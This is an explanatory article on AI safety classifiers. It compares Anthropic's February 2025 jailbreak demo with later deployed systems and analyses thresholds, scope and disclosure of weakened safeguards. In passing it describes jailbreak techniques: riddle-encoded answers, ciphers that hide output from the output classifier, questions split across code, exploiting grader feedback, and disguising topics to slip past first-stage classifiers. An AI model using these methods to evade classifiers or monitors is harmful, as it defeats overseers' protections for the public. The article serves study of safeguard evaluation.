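# Public demos of AI safety classifiers, the systems later deployed, and how to tell whether a safeguard was quietly weakened

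## What is a safety classifier, and what can a public demo of one show?

A safety classifier is a separate AI system that reads a language model's inputs or outputs and flags content its developer trained it to stop. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, use such classifiers against requests for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, among other things. People seeking this help often use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Developers occasionally put a guarded model online and invite the public to get past its safeguards, as Anthropic did for a week in February 2025.

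The system later deployed to customers can differ from the one in the demo. It may use a smaller classifier, apply different rules or exempt some users, and the demo's result then no longer applies to it. Such a change doesn't necessarily weaken the safeguard, and the developer may or may not have disclosed it.

### From request to answer

In the simplest arrangement, an input classifier checks the request first. If the request passes, the model starts answering, and an output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method behind Anthropic's demo. In that method, the output classifier gives a new score at every token (a word or part of a word), estimating whether the full answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off if the score passes a set threshold, so raising the threshold lets more through.

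These classifiers learn from a constitution, meaning written rules on allowed and disallowed content. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web post that accompanied the paper and the demo, the rules allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas. A language model writes large numbers of requests and answers for each category. The developers translate them, reword them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, then train the classifier on the result. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reasons from a written policy each time it classifies content, but a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can perform better, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*.

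A classifier that reads questions and answers separately can miss harmful exchanges. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a riddle about capturing "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift" with what is really a recipe for hydrochloric acid. The answer looks like fantasy writing to a classifier that reads it alone. The team, all at Anthropic, therefore built a classifier that reads the question and answer together, and later a two-stage system that needs less compute. A probe, which is a very small calculation on the guarded model's internal activity, scores every conversation. If the score passes a threshold, a larger classifier also reads the conversation, and a weighted sum of the two scores (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier) determines the outcome. In a month's trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet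 4.5, about 5.5% of the traffic reached the larger classifier. The probe's threshold determines which conversations the larger classifier reads, so changing the threshold changes that selection.

The effect of a flag depends on the product. The system may block the request, so that the user gets no answer or a broken-off one. The software that called the model then receives an ordinary response with a refusal marker and the name of the policy area, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The system may instead fall back to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced this fallback for Fable 5, a powerful model that the company released in June 2026. Requests that its classifiers flagged went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Or the flag may only create a log entry, as in offline monitoring, which checks conversations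 after the answer has gone out. This can lead to an account ban, but the user already has the answer.

Refusals can come from the model itself as well as from a classifier, because developers also train models to decline dangerous requests. To measure the two layers separately, Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of prompts from their red teamers (people who attack a system in order to test it) against several configurations. A Claude model without safety training gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of the prompts, probably because the attackers had distorted their questions so heavily. Safety training lowered the rate only slightly, to about 14%. Adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%.

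OpenAI appears to rely more on training the model itself to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training of the model. It lists classifiers and offline detection as further layers. For ChatGPT Agent, an earlier OpenAI product, a post on the forum LessWrong, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, collects scores of 88% and 97% for the trained refusals on two test sets and 84% for the monitor on another. Multiplying the figures for separate layers does not give a reliable figure for the whole system, because the attacks that get past trained refusals are not a random sample, and the monitor may do better or worse on them than it did in its own test.

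An outside tester can sometimes tell whether a classifier or the model itself refused a request. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes a sample response to a blocked Fable 5 request. The response has no content, only a refusal marker with the category "cyber". According to the documentation for Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a fallback is triggered only when a classifier declines a request, not when the model writes a refusal itself.

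### Errors, threshold and scope

A classifier makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless request that it flags, and a false negative is a harmful request or answer that it misses. Recall is the share of harmful items that it catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 requests arrive and 100 of them are harmful:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
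| Harmless requests | 99 (false positives) | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is only 99 out of 9,900, or 1%, but more than half of the 189 flags are on harmless requests.

Nobody knows the true number of harmful requests in live traffic, so developers tend to publish the share of all traffic that the classifiers refuse. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% for their final system. This rate shows how much the classifiers burden ordinary users, but almost nothing about recall, the share of harmful requests they catch. A classifier that had been switched off would have a refusal rate of zero. Recall has to be measured on a test set, and the result applies only to that set. The demo post reports that an updated version of the system stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts, measured on 10,000 prompts that Anthropic generated itself.

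Developers usually choose the threshold by deciding how many false positives they will accept. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while holding extra refusals under fixed limits, such as 0.5% on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. A company that becomes less tolerant of complaints can therefore raise the threshold and lower recall without intending to weaken the safeguard.

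A classifier's scope is the set of topics and tasks that its developer wants it to stop, and it determines what counts as an error. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity and attributes part of the drop to a rule change that lets users find software vulnerabilities with the model, though not write exploits for them. That part of the drop is not a gain in the classifier's accuracy.

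Some false positives are also deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the company blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin for biology was at first so wide that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A developer can narrow such a margin considerably before anything dangerous gets through, so a fall in refusals does not by itself show that a safeguard has become weaker.

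### Prototype, demo, release candidate, production system

Reports about "the classifier" often mix up systems at different stages. The research prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to 405 invited red teamers was built to test an idea. It would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. The well-known figure of a 0.38% increase in refusals belongs to a later version with a smaller classifier model and a constitution on chemical weapons only. The paper's summary gives the 3,000 hours of red teaming and the 0.38% within a few lines of each other, so a hurried reader is likely to attribute both to one system. The name has since been used for more designs. Cunningham and colleagues tested four successive ones, with rates ranging from about 0.019 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts down to 0.005.

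A public demo is a version of a classifier that a developer opens to the public for a limited time. Anthropic's demo ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and guarded a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against eight questions about chemical weapons. The company wrote that it wanted to improve the method before using it on its production systems.

A release candidate is the version that a developer tests shortly before launch and intends to deploy. Outside evaluators may test a less settled version. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how UK AISI attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 until GPT-5 launched in August. OpenAI gave the testers non-public prototypes and custom configurations, switched off its account bans for them, and selectively disabled other protections so that they could probe single components. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards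 and the testers began again. This is a sensible way to find vulnerabilities, and UK AISI judged that the full system became substantially stronger, but most of the attacks hit versions that no longer existed at launch. The LessWrong post concludes that, once OpenAI had fixed what the red teamers found, it was unclear how hard the next vulnerability would be to find.

The production system is the combination of model, classifiers, settings and exemptions that serves users on a given day, and a company can run several at once. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 to the public with its full safeguards, gave Mythos 5 to selected security partners with the cyber safeguards lifted, and planned a further version for biologists with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed. A system's behaviour can also depend on the surface, meaning the route by which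 a user reaches the model. When OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised behaviour pauses Astra, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action, while a task that runs through the API (the interface for other companies' software) stops. OpenAI sometimes specifies which configuration a result comes from. For example, it labels some of Astra's cyber results as coming from its Daybreak Blue access programme and not from the default production configuration.

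### What a demo can establish

A demo can show how long one fixed system resisted particular people on particular questions. Anthropic's demo did this well because the company left the classifiers unchanged all week so that everyone would attack the same system. It held for five days before four participants cleared all eight questions. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that works across most harmful questions in a domain. But an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and a real attacker would not have that help. In real use, Anthropic could also have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the classifiers. These differences made the demo easier to break, so a jailbreak that worked there might not work in daily use.

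The result depends heavily on who takes part. For one of their systems, Cunningham and colleagues report that no participant in the paid programme found a jailbreak that answered all the target questions in full detail, but they add in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The choice of questions matters about as much, so an organiser who picks them influences the score before anyone begins. In the earlier prototype test, only four reports contained a useful answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest.

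A demo can't show how often the classifier would block a nurse or a chemistry student, because visitors who come to attack a system send nothing like ordinary traffic. A developer could therefore make almost any demo look robust by setting the threshold low enough to block nearly everything. Testing a chatbot with set questions also doesn't establish how the classifier would perform in other uses, a limit that Sharma and colleagues acknowledge for their own red teaming. The surrounding software can also fail when the classifier works. In their prototype test, a fault let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

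### Changed, weaker, disclosed

When a production system seems less strict than it used to be, it helps to ask separately whether the safeguard changed, whether it became weaker, and whether the developer told the people relying on it. For example, an invented company, Halden, might state in January that its classifier catches 95 of the 100 harmful chemistry requests in its test set. Each row below describes a different way the example could continue.

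| What happens next | Changed? | Weaker? | Disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden installs a cheaper classifier that also catches 95 of the 100 and mentions it to nobody | Yes | Not on this test | No |
| Halden raises the threshold after complaints from students; the classifier now catches 85, and the release notes give both figures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halden makes the same change, and the release notes promise only "fewer interruptions" | Yes | Yes | No |
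| Halden retrains the classifier against a new jailbreak; it now catches 98, and the company keeps quiet | Yes | No, stronger | No |
| Halden leaves everything alone while a new jailbreak spreads that the classifier mostly misses | No | Less protective in practice | Nothing to announce at first |

A quiet weakening is a change that lets more harmful content through and that the developer does not disclose to people relying on the earlier claim. Only the change described in the release notes as "fewer interruptions" fits this definition. Halden's staff may have acted out of kindness to students, and what the notes say may be true, but the definition does not depend on motive. The company that publishes the fall from 95 to 85 has weakened its safeguard openly, so people have the facts they need to object to the decision.

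Not disclosing that a safeguard was strengthened is a lesser fault, and sometimes a reasonable precaution, since details can help attackers. Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper for that reason. Silence still harms honest users if they start to lose answers and cannot find out why. If a jailbreak spreads while Halden does nothing, the January figure becomes more misleading each week. Halden has not changed its safeguard in that case, but it is deceiving people if it knows the figure is misleading and keeps advertising the 95.

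To tell whether the classifier is "weaker", we have to test it on the full scope of the January claim. If Halden removes pesticides from the scope and then measures recall on the remaining topics, recall may well rise even though the classifier now lets through dangerous pesticide requests it used to stop. A definition of "disclosed" similarly has to specify who must be told, because a note to business customers does not reach a regulator or a member of the public who relied on the same claim.

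If a production system lets through more than the demo did, it may have been weakened, or it may never have been as strict as the demo. Showing that it was weakened requires comparing the production system itself at two dates. But if the developer told users that the demo describes the system they are using, those users have grounds for complaint if the production system is less strict from the first day, even if it never changes.

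## How did Anthropic's 2025 classifier demo differ from the system it deployed?

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it protected the model with classifiers of the same general kind as those in its February 2025 demo. It stated that these were not the demo's classifiers and might be easier to get past. They also covered a different type of weapon. Anthropic had not presented the demo as showing the system its customers were using at the time. Two other versions came before the demo.

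### The prototype

Anthropic recruited people to attack the prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants and gave them two months. Sharma and colleagues count 183 people as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. The often-quoted "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of an estimate from usage logs, which put the total at 4,720 hours with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

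To earn a reward of up to $15,000, attackers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, and only nine met it on more than six. In many of the best reports, the attackers exploited the grading rather than defeating the classifiers. They reworded a question until it looked harmless, or got the model to write so much that the answer earned points through length alone.

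Simon Willison, a software developer, complained on his blog that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, since a jailbreak for only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap. Anthropic's reason is that an untrained person would need help with many steps in a row. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this by assuming that a would-be weapon maker completes a step 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. If that person gets full answers for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest, each step succeeds 77% of the time on average (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5). The paper estimates that over 50 steps, success is about 100,000 times less likely than with an unguarded model, which gives full answers for every step.

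Over five steps, though, the same assumptions give a 27% chance of success compared with 77%, and a partial jailbreak is still useful to an attacker. So Willison's objection holds for short tasks. Anthropic acknowledges in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which accompanied the launch of Opus 4, that its protection is lower against threats that need only a little guidance.

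### The updated version

Anthropic trained the prototype's classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same large model they guarded, which made them expensive to run. It trained the next version from the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku and greatly expanded the constitution's list of permitted topics to reduce refusals.

The team tested this version with automated attacks, not human red teamers. The classifiers cut the share of jailbreak prompts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers required 23.7% more computation.

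The low refusal figure is partly due to this version's narrow topic, chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The classifiers also flagged chemistry questions more often than the average suggests, including 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### The demo

The demo was also limited to chemical weapons. It opened the day Anthropic announced the updated version, so it probably used that version or something close to it. Anthropic did not name the classifiers in its post.

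Anthropic counts 339 jailbreakers, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. But the bar chart in the same post shows that 339 people passed the first question, and Anthropic describes the group that way in its safeguards report. The figure seems to exclude everyone who never passed that question. Four out of 339 is therefore the success rate among people who had already beaten the classifiers once, and the rate among all visitors must have been lower if anyone failed the first question.

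Of the four people who cleared all eight levels, one had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic called a second person's method borderline because it required feeding the model parts of the final answer. The other two used methods that did not meet the contest's criteria for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that each of the four spent at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. After getting seven answers, they needed at least three more hours to get the eighth.

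The jailbreakers' answers also tended to contain less harmful detail than those of an unguarded model. On the sixth question, for example, passing answers scored 6.0 points for detail on average, against 9.6 for the unguarded model. Anthropic describes the unguarded scores as consistently much higher, which is true of seven questions but not the second, where the jailbreakers scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4. Participants usually moved on as soon as an answer passed, so the scores do not measure how much more they could have extracted.

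### The system of May 2025

Anthropic switched on AI Safety Level 3, a tier of protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy, when it released Opus 4. The policy, which the company had revised eight days earlier, sets rules for when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed this tier, but could not rule it out.

At launch, Anthropic's deployed classifiers did not cover the demo's eight questions, although Anthropic had also trained the model itself to refuse such requests. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the classifiers were limited at first to biological weapons, and the company was considering some other threats. A reader could easily assume that they covered the demo's questions, because the main text of the launch post describes blocking a narrow class of harmful information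 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The safeguards report contains the plainest warning about the demo. In a list of limitations, Anthropic writes: "There is no guarantee that the deployed system achieves the same level of robustness." It gives two reasons to expect less, namely that the deployed classifiers are smaller and that it aimed for a lower false positive rate. Together with the other documents, the report gives this comparison:

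| | Demo, 3–10 February 2025 | System deployed on 22 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 |
| Topic | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons at first |
| Classifier size | Larger | Smaller |
| Target false positive rate | Higher | Lower |
| Exemptions | No role in the contest | For vetted organisations, from certain classifier actions |
| Patching | None during the week | Adjustments to the classifiers, often within 1 to 10 days |
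| Grader feedback | An automatic grader told participants whether an answer passed | None for ordinary users |

Anthropic did not publish the classifiers' sizes or the two target rates. The list of limitations follows a description of the prototype test, so "smaller" may partly mean smaller than the prototype's classifiers, which were certainly large.

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from five sizes of model on the same data, and at a fixed false-positive rate the smaller ones caught fewer attacks. Lowering the target for false positives also reduces the number of attacks caught, unless the classifier has improved in the meantime.

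A later paper by Cunningham and colleagues describes a "last-generation" system whose input classifier came from Claude 3.5 Haiku and whose output classifier came from a smaller model. They set its thresholds so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat. The updated February version had been allowed 0.5% extra refusals on longer WildChat conversations and 5% on single questions. If the demo used those limits, and if the last-generation system is the one Anthropic deployed in May, a rough estimate is that the tolerance for false positives fell at least fivefold.

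Both conditions are reasonable guesses. The last-generation system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 in its tests, as did the May classifiers in a bug bounty before launch. But the last-generation system's constitution covered all four kinds of weapon, not only biological ones.

### What made the demo easier to break

Other differences helped the demo's attackers, and the grader probably helped most. Participants needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback to get through the sixth question, whereas a real attacker could judge an answer only by trying to follow it.

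In production, Anthropic can patch the classifiers, which it left unchanged during the demo. Training a new one takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one or two hours, though deploying it may take days. The company also runs offline monitoring, pays other companies to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and offers bounties of up to $26,000. These measures shorten the time a jailbreak works but don't make one harder to find. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on 10 to 20% of days or fewer.

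Anthropic exempts some customers from the deployed classifiers, which opens a route of attack that the demo did not test. An attacker could pose as a legitimate laboratory or steal an exempt customer's access key. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it vets these customers by hand and watches for leaked keys. Opus 4 also performed substantially better than Sonnet 3.7 on tests related to weapons, so an answer that got past the deployed classifiers was potentially more useful to an attacker than one from the demo.

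### Did the deployed system turn out stronger anyway?

One result Anthropic published suggests the system became stronger. Anthropic used attacks from a bug bounty on an early version of the classifiers, selecting those that drew out at least half the detail of an unguarded answer. The release candidate for May blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system, which means it missed 17 in every 1,000 instead of 69.

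However, the earlier system in this comparison is apparently the prototype rather than the demo, because Anthropic says that system withstood thousands of hours of red teaming without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, and someone did find one in the demo. The release candidate therefore did better than the prototype on old attacks, but how it compares with the demo is still unknown.

Replaying old attacks can't show how well a classifier will stop new ones. The people who wrote the old attacks were looking for blind spots in a different system. They would look for new blind spots if they faced new classifiers, but stored prompts don't adapt. The average miss rate can also hide a pattern. If all 17 misses in 1,000 rely on one method, an attacker who learns that method may get through nearly every time.

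Developers also learn from old attacks, so a high score on them is less impressive. Anthropic split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Because the later prompts came from the same red-teaming programme, this is good evidence only that Anthropic can patch against a familiar style of attack. The training also raised the false-positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

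Results from new attackers are more informative. Before launch, red teamers found several methods that extracted relevant information from systems under test. Most gave badly degraded answers, and Anthropic writes that it had effective fixes. It did not publish how many hours or attempts this took, so the result can't be compared with the demo's 3,700 hours. Cunningham and colleagues give such numbers for their last-generation system. In 695,000 queries, red teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours of work by the attackers' own account. If this was the May system, it scored 98.3% on old attacks, but new attacks produced at least four universal jailbreaks.

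The 27 hours isn't necessarily a worse result than the demo's 50, because the questions were different. Also, Anthropic estimated the demo's hours, while the attackers reported the later ones themselves.

Anthropic also tested how useful a working jailbreak would be. It asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, another had an unguarded model, and a third had a guarded model with an expert's jailbreak built into a tool. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the unguarded-model group did significantly better than both. This suggests that the jailbreak damaged the model's answers. Each group had only about eight people, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Anthropic also cautions against assuming that other jailbreaks do the same damage.

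### The next generation

In January 2026, Anthropic published its two-stage design, which combines a probe with a larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues also presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their paper compares four systems, and its figures are more useful than the demo's for judging what customers had, because they put attacks and refusals on live traffic side by side:

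| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals on live traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single classifier reading question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
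| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system went through an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack answered all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The drop in cost is too large to doubt, but the gain in robustness is less certain than it looks in the table. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would be expected to produce between three and four vulnerabilities. If each query had an equal and independent chance of success, there would still be one or none about one time in nine by luck. Between systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave the red teamers sample questions with marking schemes. These changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the low count somewhat more impressive.

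In its blog post about the new system, Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% for the research version of early 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the 0.073% that the paper gives for the last generation on live traffic, the drop is about 32%. Anthropic also describes a month of "deployment" in the post, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "shadow deployment", a term that usually means that a system scores real traffic without acting on its scores. The paper does state that the system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, the 87% figure would mislead a customer who wanted to know how much stricter or looser their own service had become.

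### Was this a quiet weakening?

Anthropic built a different safeguard between February and May 2025, but no customer lost the demo's protection, because Anthropic had not yet deployed it. Its earlier models ran under a lower tier of protections, with trained refusals and more basic automated detection, so someone moving from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 gained the new classifiers.

The deployed classifiers were weaker than the demo's on chemical weapons, which Anthropic had not yet included in their scope. The comparison has no clear meaning for biological weapons, because Anthropic had not trained the demo's classifiers to block that subject. Anthropic could have compared the methods by training classifiers of both sizes on the same biological rules and having new attackers try to beat each one, but it has published no such test. The deployed classifiers' smaller size and lower target for false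 positives are good reasons to suspect that their method was somewhat easier to beat in a contest like the demo's. In ordinary use, however, attackers may well have had a harder time than they did in February, because they had no grader and Anthropic was patching weaknesses.

Anthropic disclosed the differences in writing at launch, including those that reflected badly on the new system, so this was not a quiet weakening as the term is used here. It also stated whether size and false positives had gone up or down. But the disclosure was hard to find and use. The limit to biological weapons is in a footnote, the warning about robustness is on the twelfth page of a technical report, and neither comes with figures. The demo post, where most people would look first, has a change log that ends on 18 February 2025. Its readers learn that Anthropic meant to improve the method before deploying it,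 but not that the deployed classifiers were smaller and covered a different kind of weapon.

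## What can a developer change between a demo and deployment?

The classifiers Anthropic deployed in May 2025 differed from the demo's in size, topic and target for false positives, but a developer can change much more without renaming the model or the product. Developers often have ordinary reasons for such changes, because classifiers cost money, delay answers and block honest users. A developer may also conclude that a model doesn't need them. When Anthropic launched Opus 4, it wrote that it might turn off the new protections if it determined that the model was not dangerous enough to require them.

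### Threshold

Raising the threshold is the easiest change because it requires no retraining. Complaints about blocked requests are an obvious reason to raise it, but doing so can greatly reduce recall.

In a simplified example, a classifier's scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and its scores for harmful requests follow one with mean 3. Both have a standard deviation of 1. Because the distributions overlap, every threshold produces some errors. At a threshold of 2.33, the classifier flags 1% of harmless requests and about 75% of harmful ones, so its recall is about 75%. To cut false positives to 0.1%, the developer has to raise the threshold to 3.09. That is slightly above the average harmful score, so recall drops to about 46%.

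If the developer also retrains the classifier so that harmful requests score 4 on average and harmless ones still score around 0, recall at the threshold of 3.09 is about 82%.

| | Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 2.33 | 1% | 75% |
| Higher threshold, same classifier | 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% |
| Higher threshold, retrained classifier | 3.09 | 0.1% | 82% |

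The developer can truthfully announce 90% fewer false positives with or without the retraining. But the share of harmful requests that get through rises from 25% to 54% without retraining and falls to 18% with it. The false-positive rate depends only on the threshold and the harmless curve, so it doesn't measure how many harmful requests score below the threshold. To keep recall at 75%, retraining would have to raise the harmful mean to about 3.76. If it raised the mean by less, the classifier would be better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, but the safeguard would let more harmful requests through than before.

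The higher threshold catches even fewer harmful requests when attackers use jailbreaks. If an attacker's rewording lowers the average harmful score from 3 to 2, the original classifier catches about 37% of these requests at the old threshold and 14% at the new one. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so these percentages only illustrate the effect.

When a developer reduces refusals, users see the drop whether recall has gone up or down, and some see a much larger change than others. When Sharma and colleagues ran the updated February 2025 classifiers on 1,000 everyday conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked an extra 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. Systems with the same refusal rate on one dataset can also differ on other traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to the same refusal rate on WildChat, yet one refused about twice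 as much live traffic as the other.

When a developer changes a classifier's threshold, earlier recall figures no longer apply. If it kept the scores of its old test prompts, the developer can quickly recalculate recall at the new threshold, but it can't do the same for the time attackers would need to find a jailbreak.

### Scope

A developer may narrow a classifier's scope because its rules block legitimate work, or widen it because a new threat has appeared. Some rules look unnecessary but prevent attacks. For example, the input classifier that Sharma and colleagues trained against chemical weapons also had to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher, whatever the message was about. Dropping that rule would allow harmless cipher puzzles, but it would also help attackers, who use ciphers to hide the model's answers from the output classifier.

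Halden, the invented company from earlier, could improve its classifier's measured accuracy by dropping pesticides from the scope. Suppose its test set contains 100 harmful requests, 40 of them about dangerous pesticides, and 900 harmless requests. The classifier catches 95 of the harmful requests, including 36 of the 40 about pesticides, and wrongly flags 27 of the harmless ones. After farmers complain, Halden relabels questions about pesticides as harmless and retrains the classifier, which then lets all 40 pesticide requests through and treats the other requests as before.

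| | Old rules and classifier | New rules and classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Requests counted as harmful | 100 | 60 |
| Harmful requests caught | 95 (95%) | 59 (98%) |
| Requests counted as harmless | 900 | 940 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 27 (3.0%) | 27 (2.9%) |
| Requests harmful under the old rules that get through | 5 | 41 |

Both error rates have improved, although the classifier now lets through eight times as many of the requests that were harmful under the old rules. Halden can make the improvement look even larger by grading the old classifier under the new rules, so that its 36 pesticide flags count as false positives. Halden can then report that false positives fell from 63 to 27.

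The new rules may still be better. If nearly all the pesticide requests came from farmers with ordinary questions, Halden has corrected a mistake. But Halden has to grade both classifiers under the old rules to find out how much more gets through.

When a developer changes which topics a classifier covers, users tend to notice that a whole topic is newly allowed or blocked. Earlier test results for that topic no longer apply. Results for other topics may still hold, but the developer should recheck them if it retrained the classifier.

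A developer that switches test sets can report a large rise or fall in coverage without changing the classifier or its scope. Before launching Opus 4, Anthropic found that its classifiers blocked 64.6% of the items in WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons. They blocked 72.3% in a virology test and 100% in a set from the company's own trial on planning a biological attack. Anthropic did not aim for 100% on the two outside tests because they leave out some of the most dangerous questions.

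### Size, design and training data

A smaller classifier is cheaper and faster, which is a good reason to use one in production, as Anthropic did in 2025. Much of the saving comes from processing inputs. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, Sharma and colleagues found that inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600, so the input classifier reads roughly 97% of the text. Users may get faster answers, but they can't directly see the classifier's size. Unless the developer publishes it, they can't tell that results from the larger classifier no longer apply.

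The need for speed also affects how a classifier gives its verdict. In the same paper, the output classifier performed better when it gave its verdict as a word than when it used the running score described earlier. The team explained in an appendix that it chose the running score anyway because this made it simpler to show users an answer while the model was still writing it. A developer could make the same choice between a demo and deployment, and users would probably welcome the quicker answers.

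A design that needs less computation can also be stronger. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model takes about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. On stored jailbreaks, their probe almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the two worked much better than using either alone, probably because they tended to make different mistakes.

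When the design changes, the hours spent red-teaming the old version no longer show how hard the system is to break. Anthropic's earlier classifiers were weak against attacks in which someone scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and told the model to reassemble them. The team expected a classifier that reads questions and answers together to catch more of these attacks. Attackers who had specialised in the old weakness would have to start again, but the new design may have weaknesses that nobody has looked for yet.

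Developers retrain classifiers on new data to stop a jailbreak or to reduce false positives. Anthropic states on its page about voluntary commitments that it regularly updates its detection methods, including classifiers. Customers who read this know to expect changes, but not when they happen or what effect they have.

Adding harmless examples to the training data can help a classifier catch more attacks. Sharma and colleagues report that robustness improved by over 40% when they added training data generated from the list of permitted topics. This is because a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to keep false positives down, and a high threshold lets more attacks through. A developer that removes such data to save time could weaken the safeguard without changing the rules on forbidden content.

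Retraining can also improve a classifier's average result while undoing an earlier fix for one kind of jailbreak. The team therefore recommends repeating tests for particular kinds of jailbreak after each update. Users are unlikely to notice the lost protection, though they may see odd new refusals. A developer can claim an old result for the retrained classifier only after repeating the test on it.

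### Which conversations the classifiers read

Running the best classifier on everything takes a lot of compute, so developers often use a lighter one to select what the best one checks, as in the two-stage systems that Cunningham and colleagues built. In the version with two ordinary classifiers, the lighter one passed on only about 10% of traffic but still accounted for 77% of the compute, because it ran on all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first stage checks whether the content is about biology. An attacker who disguises the topic well enough may never reach the second stage.

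Suppose that the first stage passes on 90% of harmful conversations and that the second catches 95% of those it receives. The system then catches 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95). If the developer raises the first stage's threshold to save money, so that it passes on only 70%, the system catches 66.5%. The second classifier still catches 95% of the harmful conversations it receives, but that figure now overstates the whole system's catch rate by much more. Users would notice almost nothing, except perhaps slightly fewer refusals.

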